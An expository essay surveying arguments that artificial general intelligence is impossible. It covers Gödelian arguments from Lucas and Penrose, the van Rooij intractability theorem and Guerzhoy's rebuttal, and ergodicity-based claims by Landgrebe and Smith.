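A Turing machine can list the theorems of any formal system, and whatever statements a Turing machine lists, some formal system can prove. Gödel's theorems therefore apply to computers. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the mathematical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
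2. If F is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine cannot produce its Gödel sentence, G, as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because it creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas points out that even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding one Gödel sentence after another has a further one it cannot prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must present one definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot prove.

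Alan Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He observed that people often give wrong answers too, and that beating one machine is a petty triumph, since there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replies that he is asking only whether people and machines are the same, not whether people are superior. He argues that if every machine fails at something a person can do, however trivial, then the person is not a machine. This reply is reasonable, provided that the person really can do the thing in question.

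The argument fails because it requires a mathematician to know that F is consistent, which she has not proved. Suppose a machine's mathematical output is exactly the theorems of F. The mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, because the sentence states only that F does not prove it. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she must also establish that F is consistent. She can point out that nobody has ever found a contradiction in F, but this does not prove that F is consistent, and the machine has not found a contradiction either.

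She has a better answer for some systems. If F is Peano Arithmetic, she can prove its consistency from stronger axioms, so she knows something that this machine cannot prove. But this only shows that her reasoning goes beyond Peano Arithmetic. Suppose the machine now prints out another system, millions of pages long, that supposedly proves exactly the mathematics she could ever prove. To show that she can outdo this system, she would have to know that it is consistent, and she could hardly learn that by reading it.

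Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if a sound formal system (one that proves only truths) captured our reasoning, we should expect to be unable to prove that the system is consistent. We could still prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. He finds nothing paradoxical in this, because the system might be as complex as the brain.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) considers whether an idealised person, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, could always tell whether a system is consistent. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Adding the hypothesis to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom gives a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so nobody now knows whether the system is consistent. Anyone who could judge the consistency of every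 system could settle all problems of this type, which no Turing machine can do. Assuming at the outset that people have this power, even in principle, therefore means assuming what Lucas set out to prove.

Lucas accepts that Gödel's proof establishes only the conditional. He also reports the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system would assert anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they find it contradicts another. He calls our contradictions mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and thinks it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

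It may well be reasonable, but a policy of correcting contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. In a lecture in 1951 he argued that at least one of these claims must be true:

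- The human mind, even in pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine.
- There are mathematical problems that no proof the human mind can conceive would ever solve.

Suppose that some machine could prove exactly what people can prove in principle, and that people can prove only truths. By the first incompleteness theorem, there would be some truth that the machine could not prove. People could not prove it either, because they can prove only what the machine can.

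Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine and can solve any mathematical problem, but he did not think he could prove this. He accepted that a machine might equal human mathematical ability. If so, he said, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine produced was correct. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in his 1967 criticism of Lucas.

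Koellner tests these ideas by stating assumptions about truth, formal systems and what an idealised mind can prove. To be generous to Lucas, he assumes that the idealised mind knows every truth of logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's disjunction can be proved from these assumptions. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out which claims about minds and machines are compatible with these assumptions.

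| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine matches it | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows to match it | No (Reinhardt) |

So the idealised mind could be a Turing machine, and could even know that it is one, but it could not know which one. Lucas's reasoning shows at most that I could not know of any particular machine that I am it, and I could still be a machine. These results show that Gödel's theorems alone cannot rule out that the mind is a machine, but they don't show that it is one.

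### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. His critics can accept this, because mathematicians might still use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound.

In a reply to nine reviewers, Penrose (1996) accepts that mathematical reasoning could logically be unsound or follow an unknowable algorithm, but he finds both explanations implausible. He says individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them against a common standard of proof, and that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. He also doubts that evolution could have produced an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, since advanced mathematics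 was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. That seems right, but Penrose also needs this general ability to be non-computational, and his evolutionary argument doesn't show that it is.

Penrose also argues that if mathematicians follow an algorithm, they should be able to see that it is sound, because each axiom would look true and each rule valid. Chalmers objects that a program simulating a brain, or a neural network, need not be built out of recognisable axioms and rules. Logicians can always construct a formal system with the same output, but its "rules" might be as hard to understand as the original program. Penrose answers that people would at least know the procedures they had used to build or train an intelligent robot, and could derive the formal system from those. But people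 can know exactly what a system is without knowing that it is consistent, as the Riemann example shows.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, meant to avoid the need to examine F at all. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures all the mathematical reasoning open to me. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. My reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, the system that results from adding "I am F" to F.
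3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, if I am F.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, which is exactly the sort of reasoning F′ is supposed to capture.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than Lucas's, but that its mistake is to let the mathematician be certain that her own reasoning is sound. That certainty leads to a contradiction even if we assume nothing about computers. Suppose Ann is certain that everything she believes is true, and consider the statement "Ann does not believe this statement". If she believed it, it would be false, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the statement means, so she now believes it, which makes it false.

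Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if we consider only statements that some particular computation never stops. He imagines a being that correctly judges every statement of this kind and trusts its own judgements. This being is not a computer, and Ann's paradoxical statement is not of the kind it judges. The example shows that a being could trust its own soundness without contradiction, but not that people are in that position. Gödel's second theorem rules out a computer in that position, so either mathematicians are not computers, as Penrose concludes, or they do not know for certain that they are sound, as Chalmers concludes.

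Later work has not rescued Penrose's argument. The argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements that themselves involve truth and provability, and such notions easily lead to paradoxes. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a natural system with these notions and finds that the argument is invalid in it. The system can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022) is more sympathetic. It uses Koellner's system and draws the weaker conclusion that if a formal system captures human mathematics, people still know at least one truth that they cannot derive from it, but that truth is not a statement of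 arithmetic.

Like Penrose, Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. His reason is that mathematicians arrive at proofs by insight and rough reasoning rather than by mechanically searching through possible proofs. But he thinks Penrose's argument does nothing to support this view. He also lists several technical errors in the book, which Penrose largely accepted, though Feferman agrees that correcting them would not change the main argument.

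### What the argument would rule out

If Lucas's argument worked, it would show that no consistent program can prove all the mathematics that an idealised person can. This would matter a great deal to the philosophy of mind but much less to AGI, because AGI only has to match real people. Scientists and company directors have never had to prove the Gödel sentences of their own brains to do their work. That work depends on judgements that are often wrong, and a program that made equally good judgements could do it even if the program was sometimes inconsistent.

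Lucas expects that people will be able to build machines that reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines will outdo people at many things. He denies only that one machine could reproduce all of it, and he calls the question on which machines fail "rather niggling". He allows that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might get Gödel's question right. Such a system would still be AGI by the ordinary definition, though Lucas would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense.

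Lucas answers one possible way around his argument, a machine proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. This is closer to how scientists work. Lucas replies that the machine must choose these statements by some rule, and that Gödel's method applies to the rule as well. But the method again gives only a conditional result, so the person still has to know that the machine's final conclusions are consistent.

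Penrose's claim is broader than Lucas's. He thinks that understanding in general is non-computational, so that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose any computer. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could achieve the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of a fictional robot in his book. Chatbots running on ordinary computers now produce such dialogue. Penrose could still say that they lack real understanding and that harder questions will reveal this, but that is an empirical claim, which Gödel's theorems do not establish.

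### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose regards the brain as physical, so if no computer can do what it does, it must use physics that no computer can simulate. Known quantum mechanics is not enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate finite quantum systems, however slowly. Penrose therefore proposes that a future theory uniting quantum and classical physics will be non-computable. The new physics would appear when a quantum system "collapses" from a combination of several states into one. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggest that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. They call their theory *orchestrated objective reduction*, or Orch OR.

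Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that the physical theory had "yet to be discovered". He expects it to agree with existing physics in almost every observation, as Einstein's theory of gravity mostly agrees with Newton's. He also concedes that no experiment could directly show that the physical world is non-computable. Physicists would have to test the theory in other ways and then accept non-computability as one of its consequences. So finding quantum effects in microtubules would support only part of the proposal.

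Chalmers points out that without the Gödelian argument, there is little reason to think physics is non-computable. He adds that quantum processes in microtubules seem no better than computation at explaining why anyone is conscious. Feferman calls the search for non-computable physics "quixotic", though he says physics is outside his competence. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland published a detailed critique of the microtubule theory. Penrose and Hameroff called the critique highly misleading and in some respects factually incorrect. The theory was still under discussion in 2014, when *Physics of Life Reviews* published *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"*. Even if the theory is right, it counts only against AGI on conventional computers.

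### Undecidability and the simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from minds to the universe in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system with a finite list of axioms. By Gödel's theorem, some truths expressible in the theory would have no proof in it, and they suggest that these include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They also cite physical questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, such as whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. They conclude that a complete theory needs a non-algorithmic ingredient. They argue that the universe therefore cannot be a simulation, because every simulation runs an algorithm. If they are right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is also false.

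*Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on the paper, objects that it confuses what people can prove about the universe with what a computer would need to run it. To rule out a simulation, someone would have to show that some physical process performs *hypercomputation*, meaning that it computes what no Turing machine can. Nobody has found such a process. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, yet a computer can run any program one step at a time. Similarly, a computer might simulate a collection of particles from moment to moment even if no general method could predict whether they would ever reach equilibrium.

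Faizal and colleagues also give no independent support to Lucas and Penrose's argument, because they cite it as having already shown that human understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof.

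## Has learning a human-like mind from data been proved intractable?

Gödel's theorems apply even to a computer with unlimited time and memory. Another mathematical argument against AGI grants that some computer program could behave as people do, but claims that nobody could find it by training a machine on data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues published this argument as a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that creating human-level cognition is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too, and they call the task "intrinsically computationally intractable".

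If the proof is valid, it matters more to AI companies than any of Gödel's results, because they hope to build AGI by training systems on data.

### NP-hardness

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

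For many problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Suppose a host knows which of 100 guests have met and wants to seat 20 who are all strangers to one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 190 pairs. The obvious way to find a group is to check every possible group of 20, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ of them. Cleverer methods exist, but every known method still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of guests in the worst case.

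*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and *P* is the class of those it can quickly solve. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved that P ≠ NP.

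The usual way to show that a new problem is NP-hard is a *reduction*, which translates a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. The problem of finding strangers is NP-hard. Suppose another host wants 20 guests who have all met one another. Swapping "have met" and "have not met" for every pair on a guest list from the first problem turns any group of strangers into a group of acquaintances. Anyone with a fast way to find acquaintances could therefore also find strangers quickly, so finding acquaintances is NP-hard too.

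A result of this kind concerns the worst case. It means no fast method works for every guest list (if P ≠ NP), but some lists can be easy. For example, if the guests come from several families and have met only their own relatives, the largest group of acquaintances is the largest family.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it, *b*, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The data contain no errors or bias, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The thought experiment also assumes that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a suitable program must exist.

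The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, or produce a program that is very human-like. Let B be the set of all the behaviours that the program could output and Bₛ the ones a person might show in situation *s*. Picking at random gives a human-like behaviour with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. With some non-negligible probability, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that:

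Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *n* is the length of a situation's description and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance. This margin must also be non-negligible, which means that for large *n* it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose one of four possible behaviours is human-like, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, the program has to be right only 25.0001% of the time.

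Van Rooij and colleagues call this task *AI-by-Learning*. To prove that it is intractable, they use a reduction from an artificial problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some fast program, no longer than a given limit, always produces the right answer.
- **Chance:** no program within that limit, however slow, is right noticeably more than half the time.

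The solver has to work out which. This is hard because answers from a short program can look random to anyone who doesn't have the program, much as a coded message looks random without the key. Hirahara (2022) proved the problem intractable in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, settling a long-standing question about how hard it is to learn efficient programs.

Now suppose that someone had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

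1. Give M the examples, treating each input as a "situation" and each answer as a "behaviour".
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".

In the Chance case, no program that M is allowed to produce could pass the test. In the Perfect case, a good program exists, so M will almost certainly produce one that beats chance within a reasonable number of attempts. The procedure is fast if M is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so no fast M can exist.

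The conclusion depends on the unproved conjecture that no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even if it uses randomness and occasionally makes mistakes. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP. The proof needs this conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, because the procedure uses random samples. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the University of Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) describes both conjectures as widely believed but unproven. Relying on the stronger one is a minor weakness, since modern cryptography would be insecure if it were false.

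### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

A small example shows why learning is so hard in general. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures made of ten black or white pixels. A yes-or-no rule gives an answer for each picture, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. (For *n* pixels there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.) Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for 1,000 of the pictures. About 16.8 million rules still fit those answers, and for each of the other 24 pictures, exactly half of these rules give the answer "yes". If the rule could be anything, the learner can do no better than guess on pictures it hasn't seen, and it would need all 1,024 answers to identify the rule.

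Now suppose the learner assumes that the rule is "the picture is dark if at least *t* pixels are black". Only 12 rules are left, with *t* running from 0 to 11. If a picture with five black pixels isn't dark and a picture with six is, *t* must be 6, and the learner can classify all 1,024 pictures after seeing two. A dozen pictures chosen at random would usually include one with five black pixels and one with six.

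The assumption that only the number of black pixels matters is an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that a learner needs one. Every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen when its results are averaged over all possible rules. One method can therefore beat another on some rules only by doing worse on others. The learner that counts black pixels, for example, would do badly if the real rule were "the third pixel is black".

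The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is good at finding every possible pattern, but people aren't such learners. They can still learn because the world contains some patterns and not others, and their own biases roughly suit the patterns it contains. An AGI would need biases that suit the same world, and the theorems give no reason to think that a machine can't have them.

### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

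The Ingenia theorem has a similar gap. Guerzhoy argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that D means different things in the thought experiment and the proof. In the thought experiment, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the first step of the proof, M receives examples from a distribution that may be unrelated to human behaviour. A method could fail on those examples without contradicting the assumption that it can learn human behaviour.

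The proof is valid if M has to learn from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The appendix to the original paper requires this, since M must work "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples. It shows that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. Chess players make legal moves, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and the scenes they look at are built from objects with edges and surfaces. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The problem is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition in the formula involves only two variables, so showing that a particular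 formula is hard to solve requires examining that formula.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. One of his examples is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. The proof never uses any fact about human behaviour, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done since 2012. Guerzhoy grants a remote possibility that the networks have succeeded at an intractable task. He therefore adds a task that is clearly tractable, which is learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would make this intractable as well.

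Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty. They argue that if Dr Ingenia fails with perfect data, real engineers with messy data will certainly fail. Guerzhoy replies that they made Dr Ingenia's problem easier than the real one in some respects but harder in another, by demanding a method that works on every distribution. A problem that is harder in even one respect can't serve as a lower bound.

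Experience elsewhere in computing also suggests that a problem's worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to its usual difficulty. According to Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while secret codes remain unbreakable. Codes stay secure because cryptographers deliberately make them hard to break, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn.

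The rebuttal succeeds against the proof as published, but it doesn't show that anyone can build AGI, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. He notes that nobody has shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. His paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original theorem.

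### Could someone repair the proof?

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of it, which nobody has. Defining it only as a distribution that a computer can sample quickly is too broad, because that includes distributions in which people habitually utter ungrammatical nonsense. Someone might try to prove that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof would be highly interesting, but the original paper doesn't contain one.

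Another way to repair the proof is to look for something unlearnable within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. For example, a person might encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that the sender uses only once. No machine could learn to predict the coded message without seeing the pad, but neither could another person, and nobody would call that a lack of intelligence. Guerzhoy adds that people usually need pen and paper to carry out long algorithms. If the training data included their written steps, or a computer program for the same algorithm, learning it might become easy. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in its own right.

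*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, shows that a good model trained on the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program whose results look random, must treat all the results as almost equally likely. So a system can assign probabilities to the parts of the world it can't work out, and still learn the rest.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so what they learn about an edge in one corner applies everywhere else. This suits photographs of the real world. The proof would have to show that no comparable bias suits human behaviour, or that nobody could find it. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find one. But he points out that learning from experience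 works, where it does, because of contingent facts about our universe. An argument that it must fail for human behaviour would therefore need evidence about the universe as well as mathematics.

### How van Rooij and her colleagues defend the theorem

In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that trained systems already seem quite human-like. They answer that any existing system came from a fast procedure, or from a slow one that its builders cut short, so it can't have solved the problem. They call such systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and they expect them to make errors in exponentially many situations. They say the same of systems that model a single broad ability, such as language or vision, because each ability has to work in an unlimited range of situations.

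This answer assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour, which is what Guerzhoy disputes. It is also hard to reconcile with how small a margin over chance the theorem requires. Suppose that 1% of the situations people face are written questions, and that a chatbot is 50 percentage points more likely than random guessing to reply suitably to them. Even if it guesses at random in every other situation, it beats chance by half a percentage point overall, which is 5,000 times the margin in the example above.

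Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success in simple cases proves little. That is correct, but it also limits what the theorem implies about AGI, because the theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before learning becomes infeasible, and people can only handle situations of limited complexity. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities, because its results mainly describe the limiting behaviour of exact and fully general methods. That description doesn't fully fit the Ingenia theorem, which also covers methods that use randomness and give approximate answers, but the theorem is still a result about fully general methods.

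In 2026 two of the original team, van Rooij and Guest, restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the theorem as established and write "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". They don't mention Guerzhoy's rebuttal, which had been public since 2024. In a footnote to the preprint, they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". They also softened the preprint's claim that AI systems are decoys that "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably, changing it to "cannot realistically" in the published version.

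Other accounts of the theorem vary just as much. The Dutch trade publication Computable quotes van Rooij as calling the creation of human-level AGI "impossible", which is stronger than "intractable". An early report of a talk on the theorem, in the Dutch language and literature site Neerlandistiek (2024), describes the problem more carefully, as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy could accept that description, because an inductive bias is such an assumption.

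### Does the existence of brains refute the theorem?

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that it is intractable to find an algorithm for human-level intelligence from examples of behaviour. They think this is compatible with the existence of billions of human minds. They accept that the brain's abilities come from some algorithm, and that this algorithm may run quickly. It could still be intractable to find, just as a safe can have a combination that nobody could find by guessing.

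Children are a more difficult case for the theorem because they come to behave like other people after a couple of decades of experience, so at least one kind of learner can acquire human behaviour from limited data. Defenders of the theorem can reply that evolution gave children a head start through a search lasting billions of years. This is probably true, but it implies that learning human behaviour is feasible with the right inductive bias. The dispute is then about whether engineers can find such a bias, which the theorem doesn't address.

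Guerzhoy uses human evolution to question the assumption that P ≠ NP. Suppose this assumption makes it intractable to produce creatures with human-level language. Since a physical process on Earth produced them, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps with an observation selection effect to explain why we are around to notice it. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP. But it is easier to deny that the problem evolution solved was intractable. The Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think it was, because evolution had no samples of human behaviour to imitate and did not need a method that would work on every distribution.

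### The fixed amount of computation per word

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond what the models can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Many of these arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something else, but one common argument is about how much computation a trained model can perform.

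A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The amount of arithmetic it does before each token depends on the model's size and the length of the text so far, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that a model therefore can't reliably carry out a task that needs more computation than this. The problem of the party guests is an example. If P ≠ NP, then for large enough parties no model can always answer correctly, in a single word, whether the guest list contains a group of strangers of a given size.

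The limit is real, but a model can write out its working before it answers. Each extra token brings another round of computation, and the model can read what it has already written, so 10,000 tokens of working allow about 10,000 times as many rounds as an immediate answer. People use writing in much the same way. Few could multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper the school method reduces the problem to 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition. A model can also write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it for millions of steps.

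Letting a model work for longer or use outside tools would not make exponentially long tasks feasible, and Sikka and Sikka's argument still applies to those tasks. But it applies to people too, and AGI only has to do as well as people do. For example, no host can be sure of finding the largest group of mutual strangers at a party of 10,000. A more serious worry is that a model may make a mistake during a long calculation and carry it through to the end. How often that happens depends on the model and the task, so only experiments can measure it.

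## Can computers capture complex systems, living bodies and unspoken know-how?

The Ingenia theorem uses no facts about people, so it cannot show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Other arguments against AGI start from what people are like. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a system too complex for anyone to model. Some biologists and philosophers argue that living things can spot opportunities that no program could find. Others argue that much of what people know can't be put into words, or depends on having a body.

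### The argument from complex systems

In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. To build an AGI, people would need technology at least as intelligent as they are.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
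4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour people can capture in equations. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a summary of a seminar on their book at a Swiss university, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. The climate, the stock market and living organisms are complex systems. Their parts interact in ways that depend on context, they constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, and their range of possible states changes over time.

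Landgrebe and Smith argue that more computing power won't help if nobody can find an adequate model, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement models. They accept that partial models exist, such as those used in weather forecasting, which give detailed forecasts for the next few days and much vaguer ones after that. But they think partial models will never add up to general intelligence, even at the level of a crow.

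### Ergodicity

In their latest essay, Landgrebe and Smith use the idea of ergodicity to explain why complex systems resist modelling. A process is *ergodic* if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. If one person rolls a die a million times, the average is about 3.5, and if a million people each roll a die once, the average is also about 3.5. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

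lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average along one history, and the right side is the average over all histories. A process is non-ergodic if the two sides differ or if the left side never converges.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to gain 5% per round. Now suppose that four gamblers start with £100 each and, between them, get each of the four possible results of two rounds:

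| Two rounds | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | £225 |
| Win, lose | £90 |
| Lose, win | £90 |
| Lose, lose | £36 |

Their average wealth is £110.25, matching the expected gain of 5% per round, but three of the four have lost money. In the long run, a gambler wins about half the rounds. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth is typically multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about £13,150 because a few very lucky gamblers hold nearly all the money, but the middle gambler has about 52p and only 14% are ahead.

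This process is non-ergodic, but a two-line program models it exactly:

- Start with £100.
- In each round, toss a fair coin and multiply by 1.5 for heads or 0.6 for tails.

Neither the program nor a person can predict the next toss. The process is also easy to learn, since anyone who records how a gambler's wealth changes from round to round will soon notice that it is always multiplied by one of two factors, each about equally often. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model and learn.

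Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its recurrent patterns. That may be true, but their argument then depends on the lack of recurrent patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. And complex systems do have some recurrent patterns. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that language models produce mostly correct syntax, which would be impossible if language had no patterns to learn. The question is whether there are enough patterns for a machine to become generally intelligent by learning them, and we can't answer that from the definition of ergodicity.

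### Distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to AI through the way machines learn. Training adjusts a system, *f*, to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the system's answer is. A low average error on the examples is a good sign only if later cases resemble them. The usual mathematical guarantees assume that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. A difference between their distributions is called *distribution shift*.

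In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), Ragnar Fjelland of the University of Bergen gives the example of a system that a team at the University of Washington trained to tell huskies from wolves. It was right 90% of the time, but the team discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would fail on pictures of huskies in the snow.

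Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the data a machine receives in use will always differ from its training data. But non-ergodicity and distribution shift can each occur without the other. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The process is non-ergodic because the average over all histories is 50% heads, while every single history settles at 90% or 10%. Yet the chosen coin never changes, and about ten tosses will usually show which one it is. Conversely, a system trained only on July's weather will do badly in January, even if the climate is ergodic, so that a long enough record would show every kind of weather in the right proportion.

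*Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (2022) gives a method for making a series of predictions. The method is *universally consistent*, which roughly means that its average error approaches the best achievable as the data accumulate. It works whenever the inputs are *stationary*, meaning that their statistical properties don't change over time, and the proof shows that ergodicity is "superfluous". *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) proves that ergodicity isn't enough in another setting, where no single method is consistent for every process that is both stationary and ergodic.

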